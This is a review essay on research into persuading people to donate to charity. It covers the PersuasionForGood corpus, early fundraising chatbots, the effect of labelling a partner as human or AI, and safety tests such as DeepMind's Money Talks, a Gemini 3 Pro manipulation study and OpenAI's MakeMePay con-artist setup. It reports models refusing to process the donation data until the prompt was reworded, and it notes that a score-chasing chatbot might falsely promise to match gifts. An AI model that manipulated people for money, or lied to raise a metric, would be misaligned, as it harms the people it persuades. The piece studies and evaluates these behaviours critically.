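The models often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between pairs of models, and all three chose the same strategy for only 34% of messages. Some of the disagreement arises because the scheme has separate labels for similar strategies, such as emotional, empathy and sympathy appeals. An expert accepted 84 of the 100 labels they reviewed, but they were checking the model's answers rather than labelling the messages from scratch. Labelling errors tend to hide real differences between strategies, so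 the true links to giving may be somewhat stronger than measured.

Testing dozens of strategies also makes some seem related to giving only by chance. Petrova and colleagues tested the 22 strategies that appeared in at least 20 conversations and applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the strategy and giving were unrelated. With 22 tests, a p-value of 0.0015 becomes about 0.03, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but a p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.22, which is well above it.

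Guilt induction was the only strategy with a significantly lower donation rate. People gave in 33% of the 104 conversations that one model labeled as using guilt and in 56% of the others. Mistral and Phi-4 labeled only 35 and 36 conversations this way, and just 16 got the label from all three models, but the gap in donation rates was 23 or 24 percentage points with each model's labels.

Reciprocity, such as offering to match the persuadee's gift, had the most robust positive link to donating. The donation rate was 72% in dialogues that used it and 52% in those that didn't. The gap was only 10 points with Phi-4's labels and 6 points with Mistral's, and the Mistral gap was not significant.

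### How much the strategies explain

After correction, none of the 11 categories was significantly associated with giving. Petrova and colleagues also used one logistic regression to estimate each persuadee's probability of giving from which of the nine most common categories the persuader used. Its pseudo R-squared was about 0.015.

The version of pseudo R-squared they used, McFadden's, measures how much the regression improves on a forecast that ignores the strategies. That simple forecast gives every persuadee a 53.6% chance of donating, the rate for the whole corpus. For each conversation, one takes the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened, and the sum of these logarithms is the forecast's log-likelihood. Then:

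pseudo R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with strategies ÷ log-likelihood without strategies)

The result is 0 if the strategies add nothing, and it approaches 1 if the regression gives the actual outcome a probability near 100% every time. A value of 0.015 is tiny. The simple forecast gives the actual outcome a probability of 50.1% on average (using the geometric mean), and adding the strategies raises that to 50.6%.

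Petrova and colleagues also had Qwen rate each persuadee message for sentiment and for interest in donating. Adding these ratings raised the pseudo R-squared to 0.082, or an average probability of 53.0%. This is still low, considering that a persuadee who writes that they would love to donate has largely revealed their decision. Among donors, each rating was at most weakly related to the amount given.

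The regression on strategy categories has an AUC of 0.58, meaning it gives a randomly chosen giver a higher probability of donating than a randomly chosen non-giver 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A regression on guilt, reciprocity, sentiment and interest does so 67% of the time.

Petrova and colleagues suggest that the order of strategies may matter more than their presence. Dutt, Sinha and colleagues had already tried something similar in *RESPER* (2021). They labelled the ways persuadees resist, such as doubting the charity or citing their own expenses, and trained a neural network to predict refusals from the sequence of strategies. They scored it with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to givers and refusers and would be about 0.5 for random guessing. The network scored 0.59 using the persuader's strategies, 0.62 using the persuadee's and 0.65 using both. The order of strategies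 therefore helps a little to predict the outcome, but the persuader's side of the conversation is still a poor guide.

Because the problem might lie in the labels, a measure that doesn't need any is useful. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, measured how much better a language model predicts one person's words when it can see what the other person wrote. In 98% of the 300 conversations they analysed, the persuader's messages helped predict the persuadee's more than the reverse. But the strength of this influence had no detectable link to donating. One reason for caution is that they count donations in 73% of these conversations, far above the corpus rate of 54%, and don't explain the difference. They also count 257 different persuadees, so some version of the data must identify workers, although Petrova and colleagues found no identifiers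 in the release.

### Does guilt put people off?

The 23-point gap may mean that guilt backfires. Petrova and colleagues suggest that people may resist when they feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose. But the gap could also arise because persuaders try guilt mainly on people who are already refusing.

Persuaders' choice of whom to try guilt on could alone produce the whole gap. In an invented example where guilt has no effect, 600 of 1,000 persuadees are keen and 70% of them give, while 400 are reluctant and 30% of them give, so 54% give overall. Persuaders try guilt on 90 of the reluctant people and 10 of the keen ones. Of these 100 people, 34 give (27 + 7). Of the other 900, 506 give, which is 56%. These rates almost reproduce the real result.

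The timing fits this explanation. When guilt first appeared early in the conversation, 46% of persuadees gave, compared with 34% when it first appeared in the middle and 16% when it first appeared late, by which time a persuader would know that things were going badly. Only the late group differed significantly from conversations without guilt. The early group had 37 conversations, too few to tell whether early guilt does any harm.

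Petrova and colleagues tried to control for reluctance by including the persuadee's average sentiment and interest in a regression. The odds of giving were still 40% lower when the persuader used guilt. But those averages cover the whole conversation, including replies after the guilt message, so they don't measure how reluctant the persuadee was just before it.

Reciprocity has the same problem in reverse. Petrova and colleagues' example begins "That's great! Every bit helps" before the persuader offers to match the donation, so the persuadee had apparently already agreed to give.

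### Guessing the size of the gift

Labruna and colleagues tried to predict the amount donated. They showed models only the persuader's messages, because persuadees often name a sum. This is a fair test for anyone who wants to score a chatbot's messages without the persuadee's replies.

At first the models often refused, citing ethical guidelines against processing attempts to talk someone into donating. Refusals became less common after the researchers added to the prompt that the dataset was created with the good intention of raising money for charity.

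The first prompt included the range of gifts in the data, $0 to $700, and a hint that people usually gave around $2. The models' predictions were far too high. The second prompt kept the hint but left out the range, which greatly reduced the errors.

For their own method, the researchers had a model score the persuader's messages for six persuasion strategies. They then trained a small neural network on 711 conversations to turn those scores into a dollar amount, and used 153 others for the final test.

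| Method | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, told the range | $68.43 | $156.05 | −1,354.91 |
| OpenAI o3, told the range | $61.02 | $148.25 | −993.21 |
| Gemma-3-12B, not told the range | $18.47 | $106.61 | −631.80 |
| OpenAI o3, not told the range | $16.18 | $97.53 | −485.14 |
| Strategy scores and trained network | $2.48 | $4.63 | −0.19 |

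R-squared compares a method's squared errors with those from guessing the average gift every time:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the method ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A negative score means the method did worse than this constant guess, and scores have no lower limit. All five results are negative. Even the trained network's squared error was 19% larger than that of the constant guess.

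A few bad guesses can produce the enormous negative numbers even if a model is close on most conversations, because squaring an error of $1 gives 1, while squaring an error of $650 gives 422,500. Suppose a model is $650 too high on four of the 153 test conversations and off by $1 on the rest. Its mean absolute error is about $18 and its root mean squared error is about $105. Gemma's errors without the range were almost exactly the same.

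Extreme gifts distort averages in the same way. Petrova and colleagues report a mean gift of $0.67 in conversations with guilt and $2.34 in the 913 without it. The $700 entry must be in the second group, since it would have pushed the first group's mean above $6. It adds 77 cents to the second group's mean, nearly half of the gap between the two.

Labruna and colleagues treat the network's much smaller errors as evidence that reasoning about strategies helps. I think most of the improvement comes from training on real gifts, which taught the network that people rarely give more than a few dollars. A better baseline would be a program that learned only the average gift from the same 711 conversations.

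### Have the models already read the corpus?

Wang and colleagues put the corpus online in 2019, so today's models may have been trained on it. Anyone can download *PersuasionForGood*, a copy that the user spawn99 uploaded to Hugging Face. Developers also deliberately train models on public dialogues. For *InstructDial* (2022), Gupta, Jiao and colleagues turned 59 open dialogue datasets into training material, with persuasion among the tasks. *Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models* (2019) describes a model trained on this corpus.

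This makes exposure likely but doesn't prove it for any particular commercial model. Searching the training data would check this directly. *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs* (2024) describes such a search for a different dialogue task, which was possible because the model, StarCoder, has public training data. Nobody seems to have published a similar search for PersuasionForGood, and most leading developers keep their training data secret.

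Labruna and colleagues argue that contamination can't explain their results on another dataset, because that dataset was released after their models' training data ends. PersuasionForGood is years older than the models, so the argument doesn't cover it. But the models' guesses of the donation amounts were very inaccurate, which is some evidence that they hadn't memorised the amounts, or at least couldn't recall them from the persuader's messages.

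Contamination matters more for some uses of the corpus than for others. If a model predicts the 2019 gifts from memory, its accuracy doesn't measure how well it can predict giving from dialogue. A model that plays the persuadee might imitate the agreeable workers in the corpus. Training on the corpus may also make a model better at persuading a new person, but that person's gift is still a real result.

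### What an automatic donation score can stand for

Text is better at showing whether someone agreed to donate. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, on the corpus plus some invented examples of failed persuasion. The probes identified donors best around the middle of the conversation, when persuadees usually say whether they will give. Later messages made the probes less accurate, and one probe wrongly classified "Have a nice day!" as a sign of successful persuasion.

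Some researchers' automatic scores measure agreement in the chat. The evaluation prompt in *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), for example, counts a clear expression of willingness as a donation. With real people this would seriously overcount donations, since 88 of the 236 persuadees who agreed to donate in 2019 gave nothing. Simulated donors can also be more willing to give than real people. Between 85% and 97% of them gave in the tests by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, so comparing those rates with the human 54% doesn't show that the model is the better fundraiser.

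A score could still be useful for choosing which versions of a chatbot to test on people, because random errors about individual conversations largely cancel out over a thousand of them. Systematic errors don't cancel out, and a chatbot that learns to raise its score may produce them. For example, it might offer to match every gift because matching offers were associated with donations in 2019. But a chatbot has no pay to give away, so it would be raising its score by lying unless its operator put up the money.

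## Chatbots trained on the corpus and tried on people

Before today's language models existed, several teams used the 2019 corpus to build chatbots that asked people for donations. These chatbots were crude, so their donation rates don't indicate what a current model can achieve. But the experiments raised the question of how much people's donations depend on whether they think a human is asking, which also affects current tests.

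### A chatbot with a fixed agenda

Shi and colleagues built their chatbot from three modules. One sorted each of the persuadee's messages into one of 14 types, such as agreeing to donate or asking about the charity. A neural network trained on the corpus classified 62% of messages correctly, and adding hand-written rules raised that to 84%.

Another module chose the next step from an agenda. After a greeting and usually some questions, the chatbot always made six appeals in the same order. It cited the charity's credentials, appealed to emotion and then to logic, promised a donation of its own, stressed that small gifts help, and told a personal story. When a persuadee agreed to donate, the chatbot asked how much and whether they would consider giving more, then confirmed the amount.

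The last module put each step into words. It used templates for questions. For appeals, it searched the corpus for similar messages from persuadees and reused a human persuader's reply from one of the three closest matches.

So the chatbot used human arguments, including some that made no sense coming from a machine, because it had no money to donate and no personal stories to tell. In the conversation Shi and colleagues print, it writes that it is not sure what it would do "if I was raising my kids in Syria". The persuadee, a parent of two, offers $1. The chatbot asks for more, and the persuadee gives $2, their whole payment for the task.

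The team tested the chatbot on 790 Mechanical Turk workers, who could each take part only once. The workers knew that any donation would be real money taken out of their $2.

Shi and colleagues randomly assigned each worker to one of eight versions of the chatbot, with about 100 people per version. The versions combined two names, "Jessie" and "Jessie (bot)", with four openings. The chatbot asked two non-personal questions (whether the worker had heard of Save the Children and had given to charity before), two personal ones (whether they knew about the dangers children face in conflict areas and whether they had kids), all four, or none. Giving was somewhat higher when the chatbot skipped the questions and proposed a donation straight away, but the difference was not significant.

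Across all versions, 45% of persuadees donated. Shi and colleagues note that this is slightly below the 54% in the human-human corpus, but they don't test the difference or treat it as a contest between the chatbot and people. With samples this large, a nine-point gap would rarely arise by chance, but it could easily have causes other than the persuader. Workers in the corpus could take part repeatedly, and their pay may have varied. Shi and colleagues also removed careless participants, such as those who typed fewer than 50 words in the conversation. People who don't want to donate may not type much either, so this rule could have raised the chatbot's rate.

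Leaving out the corpus's impossibly large gifts also lowers the human rate to about 47%, close to the chatbot's 45%. Neither study had a no-persuasion control, so the humans and the chatbot may both have persuaded few people to give.

### Gifts, intentions and ratings

Later teams replaced the agenda and the recycled sentences with language models that wrote their own messages. *Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models* describes ARDM, a system that several of these teams built on or tried to outperform. ARDM uses two copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with one trained to write like the persuaders in the corpus and the other like the persuadees.

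In *A Tailored Pre-Training Model for Task-Oriented Dialog Generation* (2020), Gu, Wu and colleagues first trained this design on 13 other dialogue collections, including television transcripts and pizza orders. They then asked human evaluators how much they were willing to donate after talking with each system. The answers averaged 0.99 for the new system and 0.62 for ARDM, presumably in dollars. Gu and colleagues conclude that their system obtained more donations, but they measured only willingness to donate, so the 0.99 isn't comparable with the corpus's average gift of $0.35.

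The evaluators also judged the two systems on fluency, logic, coherence and diversity. Each pair of scores adds up to 1 (0.82 against 0.18 overall), so they are probably the shares of evaluators who preferred each system. A large majority evidently found the new chatbot better to talk to, though it may not be better at raising money.

In *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to stop ARDM from repeating or contradicting itself, such as thanking someone who had just refused to donate. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each reply. The actual human reply from the corpus scored highest, other replies that used a persuasion strategy scored less, and repetitive or inconsistent ones scored lowest. One expert also spent about three hours marking which of the model's possible replies were acceptable, and the team trained a filter on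 those choices. On Mechanical Turk, the chatbot had a higher donation rate and average donation than earlier systems, including ARDM. The experiment included no human persuaders.

*Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) again measured people's intention to donate. It tested a chatbot designed to respond to what people wrote before making its next appeal. The system combined a store of factual answers, a general chatbot for social replies, and a language model trained to write each kind of appeal. Chen, Shi and colleagues compared it with the appeal-writing model alone. The participants were 108 students from a university class on language technology, who took part for course credit.

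The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the chatbot had increased their intention to donate. The average was 3.19 for the full system and 3.00 for the simpler one, which is not a significant difference. But the full system scored significantly higher on competence and confidence, and students wrote longer messages to it. It still had trouble with topics that weren't in its training data. When one student brought up the war in Ukraine, for example, the chatbot mentioned conflicts in other countries and said it would donate.

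These systems all learned to imitate the 2019 persuaders, successful or not, without using donations as a training signal, so there was little reason to expect them to do better than the people in the corpus.

### Separating the words from the speaker

The persuadees in the 2019 corpus were talking to another worker, and presumably knew it. Their donations may reflect both what the persuader wrote and the fact that a person was asking. The same applies to a chatbot's results, so a difference in donations between human and chatbot persuaders could come from what they wrote or from whether a person or a chatbot was asking.

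Some invented donation rates show why this matters:

| | Persuadee thinks the partner is human | Persuadee thinks the partner is AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human writes the messages | 40% | 35% |
| Model writes the messages | 50% | 45% |

In this example, the model's messages raise the donation rate by 10 points, and believing that the partner is an AI lowers it by 5.

If researchers tell everybody the truth, they compare 40% for the human with 45% for the model. The model leads by only 5 points because the disclosure cancels half of its advantage. A charity that planned to use a chatbot openly would still want this comparison. It might have to be open, since some laws require disclosure. Shi and colleagues cite a California law, in force since July 2019, that covers commercial bots.

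Researchers who want to study the messages themselves can withhold whether the persuader is a human or an AI, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the fundraiser experiment. A label then can't help or hurt either partner. But persuadees may still guess, and the model's speed or style can give it away. Some of the workers who talked to Jessie took the quick replies as a sign of a bot.

Researchers can measure the effect of the label alone by giving the same model different labels. This usually means lying to some participants, and the lie has to be convincing. In a live chat, the label can also change the conversation, because people who think they are talking to an AI may write differently and so get different answers. Keeping the text identical requires a fixed message that participants can't reply to.

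### Jessie and Jessie (bot)

Shi and colleagues gave the same chatbot different labels, but these hardly changed whether people thought it was human. The label appeared before every message, at least ten times in a normal conversation, but 36% of those who saw "Jessie (bot)" said afterwards that their partner was human, compared with 34% of those who saw "Jessie". The plain name was also a weak cue, since it doesn't explicitly identify Jessie as a person.

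The odds of donating were about 1.55 times as high among people who thought their partner was human (a coefficient of 0.44). Shi and colleagues conclude that the partner's perceived identity matters but the displayed identity doesn't.

But the researchers randomly assigned the label, not the belief, and they asked about the belief after the conversation. People who thought Jessie was human also found the chatbot warmer, more sincere and more competent, so a pleasant conversation may have made them both more likely to donate and more likely to think their partner was human. Refusing may also have made the bot easier to recognize, because people who agreed early soon reached the end of its agenda, while those who kept refusing got appeal after appeal. One participant suspected a chatbot because it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly".

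The team then looked only at people who believed the label they saw. In this group, the odds of a donation under "Jessie (bot)" were about 0.6 times those under "Jessie". But dropping everyone who doubted the label undoes the random assignment, so disclosure could appear to reduce giving even if it had no effect. Suppose that the label has no effect, and that a third of people take any chatbot for a human while the rest recognise it as a bot. If 53% of the first group and 41% of the second donate, 45% donate under each label. Keeping only the believers leaves the first group under "Jessie" and the second under "Jessie (bot)", so the comparison becomes 53% against 41%, an odds ratio of about 0.6.

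Shi and colleagues also found that the effect of suspicion, meaning a belief that contradicted the label, differed between the two labels. People who saw "Jessie" and decided it was a bot were the least likely to give, which the researchers link to the uncanny valley, the idea that almost-human things make people uneasy. But this largely repeats the earlier finding. Suspicious people think "Jessie" is a bot and "Jessie (bot)" is human. If donors tend to think their partner is human, suspicion will go with less giving under the first label and more under the second, even without any unease.

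Personal questions were associated with more giving among people who thought they were talking to a human, but not among those who thought they were talking to a bot. Being asked whether you have children may feel friendly from a person and intrusive from a machine. But a question that someone liked could also have made the chatbot seem human.

### When the AI label helps

More recent work on opinions has found the opposite effect. In the interview *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments published with S. Jung in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told them either that their partner was an AI chatbot or that it was another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite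 of the participant's initial view.

Participants argued less when they thought their partner was an AI, and they changed their minds more. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind, and see little point in trying with an AI whose position they think is fixed. Arguing also makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, so those who argue less are easier to persuade.

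The researchers tested this by changing people's reasons to argue. The AI label's advantage shrank when they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when Tomaino and Jung used a message that participants couldn't answer. These tests are better evidence for the explanation than a correlation between arguing less and changing one's mind.

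Tormala and Lu, whose study Stanford University (2025) summarises, also found people more receptive to opposing messages labelled as coming from an AI, but they explain the effect differently. They attribute it to people seeing AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading. That should make one-way messages more persuasive too, which doesn't fit well with Tomaino's result. The label may not always matter. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports a study in which a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether they perceived it as a machine or a person.

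### Why the results may differ

The 2020 and 2026 results conflict less than they seem to. Tomaino compared people who had been told different things. The equivalent comparison in the 2020 experiment, between everyone who saw "Jessie" and everyone who saw "Jessie (bot)", showed no clear difference in giving. Giving is linked to a human partner only when people are grouped by what they believed about their partner.

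*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a debate experiment in which people who thought their opponent was an AI were more likely to move toward the opponent's position. According to FBK Magazine, the researchers could not tell whether this belief made people agree or whether agreeing affected who they thought their opponent was.

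The quality of the chatbots may also explain part of the difference. Jessie misread about one message in six, so people who recognised it as a bot had often seen it fail. They used words such as "but" and "not" more than those who thought it was human, the reverse of what Tomaino found. People need those words to correct a chatbot that has misunderstood them, and they have less to correct when talking to a fluent model labelled as AI.

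Giving money is also different from changing one's mind about exercise. Most persuadees already approve of helping children, so they have no opposing view to defend, and they can refuse without arguing. A tendency to argue less with an AI would then do little to increase donations. A human partner, however, may create some social pressure to be generous. People who thought Jessie was human were more likely to give a different amount from the one they had promised, and Shi and colleagues suggest this is because people promise more to save face in front of a person. If so, the pressure affected promises more than the private donations that the researchers counted.

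It is therefore unclear whether a human baseline like the 54% is higher or lower because persuadees know that a person is asking, and nobody can correct for this by adding or subtracting a few points. A donation test could measure the effect by randomly labeling the same current model as human or AI, provided that people believed the label.

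## Money Talks, Google DeepMind's donation test

In Money Talks, researchers at Google DeepMind compared their chatbots with no persuader at all, whereas the teams that built chatbots from the 2019 corpus compared them with one another or with the people in the corpus. The test comes from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024), which tried out a set of safety tests on the company's Gemini 1.0 models. The *Gemma 2* paper later used the same methods on a newer open model and reported the results alongside those for three Gemini models.

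Google DeepMind treats persuasion as a safety matter because it can make other attacks easier, such as tricking an employee into giving away a password. Money Talks is one of its persuasion tests. Others measure whether people feel a rapport with the chatbot, and whether it can get them to click a suspicious link or talk them into a wrong answer to a factual question.

### The test and its results

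The researchers recruit participants on Prolific and tell them at the start that they will receive a £20 bonus, part of which they can donate to charity. The model then tries to persuade each participant to donate as much as possible, and afterwards the participant enters the amount they want to donate. People in the no-persuasion control enter an amount without a chat.

The first two columns of figures below are from the Gemma team. The last two are calculated from them.

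| Group | Mean gift | 95% margin | Share of the £20 | Difference from no chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | £2.61 | ± £0.70 | 13% | |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | £4.10 | ± £0.90 | 21% | £1.49 ± £1.14 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | £3.15 | ± £0.99 | 16% | £0.54 ± £1.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | £3.45 | ± £1.04 | 17% | £0.84 ± £1.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | £3.72 | ± £1.07 | 19% | £1.11 ± £1.28 |

The Gemma team got their margins by bootstrapping. A computer draws participants at random from a group's results, allowing repeats, until it has a new group of the same size. It does this many times, and the spread of the resulting means shows how much the real mean might owe to who happened to take part. To get the margin for a difference between two separate groups, one squares both margins, adds them and takes the square root. For Gemma 2 and the control group:

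√(0.70² + 1.07²) ≈ 1.28

Gemma 2's effect on the average gift could be anything from a 17p decrease to a £2.39 increase. Because that range includes zero, the control group's lower average could be due to chance.

The Gemma team found no significant difference between Gemma 2, the Gemini models and the control group. The result for Gemini 1.0 Pro is borderline. The range for its difference from the control group is 35p to £2.63, which excludes zero, and the p-value is about 0.01. The team may have checked whether the intervals around the two means overlap, which they do by 11p, but intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. However, correcting for all ten possible pairs among the five groups raises the p-value to about 0.1, while correcting only for the four comparisons with the control group raises it to about 0.04. Whether the difference is significant depends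 on this choice, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

Average donations were also higher for all four models than for the control group. Averaged across the models, the difference was £1.00 per person, with a margin of error of about 86p, which is some evidence that talking to a chatbot raised donations. But all four comparisons use the same control group, so if the people in it happened to be a little less generous than usual, every model would look more persuasive than it was. The Gemini 1.0 figures may also come from the earlier round of testing, in which case the groups weren't recruited together and might differ for reasons other than the chatbot.

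### What people give when nobody persuades them

The most useful number in the table may be £2.61, the amount people gave from a £20 bonus they had just learned about. They gave this 13% in response to a simple on-screen request, and it was 70% of what people gave after Gemma 2 tried to persuade them.

A human baseline can't show how much people would have donated without persuasion. Suppose the researchers had hired human persuaders instead of running a control group, and the humans had raised £3.70 per person. Gemma 2's £3.72 would have looked like human-level fundraising, and readers might have credited the chatbot with the full amount. Yet people would have given most of that money without any persuasion, and the rest might be due to chance.

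The same doubt applies to the 54% donation rate in the 2019 corpus, which had no control group. The £2.61 can't serve as a baseline for that rate, because it comes from different people with a much larger bonus, and because the Gemma team report only the average gift, not the share of people who donated.

Comparing Gemma 2 with the control group can't show whether a person would have done better. If skilled fundraisers had brought in £8, the models' small lead over the control group would look like a failure, whereas £3 would suggest that people are hard to persuade in this setting. Money Talks had no human persuaders. The Gemma team did use them in its test of factual questions, where they were significantly better than Gemma 2 at leading people to the wrong answer.

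In the test of rapport, participants role-played a chat between old friends with the models. Afterward, 80% agreed that they felt a personal connection with Gemma 2, and 83% called it a good listener. Gemini 1.0 Pro had the lowest score for personal connection (65%) but the highest average gift. The gifts are too uncertain to rank the models, but being likeable clearly didn't lead to large donations.

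### How much the null result rules out

A non-significant result doesn't show that the models had no effect. The upper end of Gemma 2's range, £2.39, would nearly double the average gift, and even a much smaller increase would be valuable to a charity.

The test was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Donations varied so much between people that a comparison like the one between Gemma 2 and the control group has an 80% chance of detecting a true increase only if the increase is about £1.83, or 70% of what the control group gave. An 80% chance of detecting a £1 increase would require more than three times as many participants.

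With a £20 bonus, a few generous people can noticeably raise the average donation. The Gemma team don't say how many people took part in Money Talks, but their tests of rapport and factual questions had 100 participants. If Money Talks also had 100, one person giving the full £20 instead of nothing would raise the mean by 20p, and five or six such people would account for the whole gap between Gemma 2 and the control group.

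For the same reason, the average gift is a poor way to detect new donors who give small amounts. If a chatbot persuaded 20 more people out of 100 to give £1 each, the donation rate would rise by 20 percentage points, but the mean would rise by only 20p, too little to distinguish from random variation. The researchers could easily have reported the donation rate as well.

The result is also specific to its time. Gemma 2 27B was a fairly small open model even in 2024, and far better models have appeared since. The larger 2026 experiment with professional fundraisers used a newer model and did find that AI persuasion increased donations.

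### From asking for money to arguing about policy

Google DeepMind's later work moved away from fundraising. Akbulut and colleagues wanted to measure harmful manipulation, by which they mean influencing people by bypassing their reasoning, for instance with false urgency or appeals to fear. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants (3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India). Each country had one study on public policy, one on investing and one on health supplements.

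Participants could still donate money, but only in the policy studies. In Money Talks, the model asked for the donation, whereas here it argued for or against a policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment, over at least five exchanges. The researchers then invited participants to give some of their bonus ($3, £3 or ₹180) to an invented non-profit that campaigned on the issue. They asked separately whether participants would sign a petition.

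The non-profit always took the side that the participant had ended up on, and a donation counted as a success only if that was also the model's side. The measure therefore combines whether people ended up on the model's side with whether they were then willing to donate. If 30% of the people on the model's side donate, a model that increases the share of people on its side from 50% to 60% raises the donation rate from 15% to 18% without making anyone more generous.

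About a third of the participants read the one-sided cards described earlier. The other two groups each talked to a different version of Gemini 3 Pro. Both versions had the same kind of hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues told one to use specific manipulative tactics. They gave the other no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. None of the nine studies had human persuaders.

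On policy, both versions were better than the cards at strengthening people's existing views, changing their minds and getting them to sign the petition. The paper doesn't list donations among the significant differences. People may be more willing to sign for a cause than to give money to it, but the groups may also have been too small to show a difference in donations. If the nine studies were about equally large, each group in the policy studies had about 1,100 people, enough to clearly detect a 10-point difference in which side people end up on. The resulting difference in giving, 18% against 15% in the example above, would have only about an even chance of reaching significance, and less after the researchers' correction for multiple tests.

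The cards themselves may have raised donations, whereas the control group in Money Talks got no arguments. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the choice of cards affected their results elsewhere. In the health studies, the cards carried made-up reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, and the model's advantage was smallest.

In the investment studies, participants received a small extra bonus and could stake it on the investment strategy they had just chosen, believing that it might double, stay the same or halve. Both versions of the model got significantly more people to stake some of it than the cards did. This isn't evidence about generosity, since someone who stakes a bonus hopes to get more back. In the health studies, where participants could trade part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement, the differences were not significant.

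### Manipulative tactics and national differences

Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the two versions of the model, so comparing the versions tests guilt and similar tactics better than the 2019 corpus does. An automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other. Yet the two did about equally well on every policy outcome, including donations, with no detectable advantage for the more manipulative version.

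Beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to guilt or fear, and more in conversations that cast some group as outsiders or villains. As with the links in the corpus, these don't show what each tactic does, because the model, like a human persuader, could have turned to guilt when someone resisted. No tactic was significantly linked to donating, signing or any other action.

Every outcome differed by country in all three subjects. In the policy studies, Americans were more likely to donate than Britons. Indian participants were more likely to make both kinds of commitment, although the model and the cards strengthened their beliefs less often. Akbulut and colleagues combined the experimental groups for these comparisons, so the differences may reflect how readily people in each country give or sign rather than how easily a chatbot persuades them. Either way, a human donation rate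 from one country is a doubtful baseline for a chatbot tested in another.

### Donations in the Gemini 3 Pro safety report

A smaller version of this design informed Google's decision to release Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) measures behaviour by whether people are willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition, but its tests do not include Money Talks itself. The study had 610 British participants from Prolific, of whom 421 talked to a model that had been given manipulative tactics but was not required to use them, and 189 read cards.

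Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than the cards on most measures, but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than the older model, but there was no sign that this made it more effective. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not close to the level that would trigger a warning, let alone the threshold for severe harm.

Comparing a model with its predecessor makes sense for a company deciding whether a release adds to the risk. But a study of 610 people can easily miss a small improvement, and several small improvements could add up to a large one without any single comparison being statistically significant. Comparing each model with the cards guards against this, provided the researchers keep the cards, the topics and the kind of participants the same for each model.

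## MakeMePay and other tests with a simulated donor

Google DeepMind recruited 610 people to test Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI measured persuasion more cheaply with MakeMePay, a test without human participants. In it, one language model tries to get money from another, called a simulated donor, which plays a person who has just received $100.

### How MakeMePay works

The two models chat as a con artist and a mark, the con artist's target. OpenAI tells the first model that it is a successful con artist, that its partner has been awarded some money, and that its goal is to manipulate the partner into paying. It tells the mark to be rational about how to use its $100. OpenAI (2025) used the test in its safety report on GPT-4.5, a model it released that February. An older model, GPT-4o, always played the mark, and each model tested as the con artist had 1,000 conversations with it.

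OpenAI reports how often the mark paid, which corresponds to the donation probability, and a "dollar extraction rate", which corresponds to the mean donation share. The extraction rate is the total paid divided by the $100,000 that the mark could have paid over 1,000 conversations.

GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of its conversations, more than GPT-4o or any other model in the comparison. But deep research, an OpenAI model for long research tasks, collected the most money (21% of the total), although OpenAI had turned off its web browsing.

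The two winners differ because GPT-4.5 tended to ask for only a few dollars, which the mark often agreed to pay. If all 570 of its payments had been $3, GPT-4.5 would have collected $1,710, or 1.7% of the money. Deep research collected about $21,000 from fewer than 570 payments, so its average payment was more than $36. Someone worried about fraud would probably care more about the money collected, while a charity looking for new supporters might prefer the model that got more people to give.

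The models rank differently again in MakeMeSay, another OpenAI test, in which a model tries to get GPT-4o to use a secret codeword without noticing that it is a target. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time. Deep research, the model that collected the most money, succeeded only 24% of the time, less often than GPT-4o itself.

With 1,000 conversations, the margin of error on GPT-4.5's 57% is about three percentage points, but this covers only the randomness in the models' replies. MakeMePay uses the same model as the donor every time, whereas a thousand human donors would differ in income, temper and experience of being cheated. OpenAI similarly warns that the confidence intervals for its safety tests in general can be too narrow because they leave out differences between problems.

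MakeMePay also lacks a control without persuasion. GPT-4o might give a few dollars to anyone who asks politely, in which case much of the 57% would not be due to manipulation. OpenAI could check this by having the con artist make one plain request and then stop, but it reports no such comparison.

### Persuasion in OpenAI's safety rules

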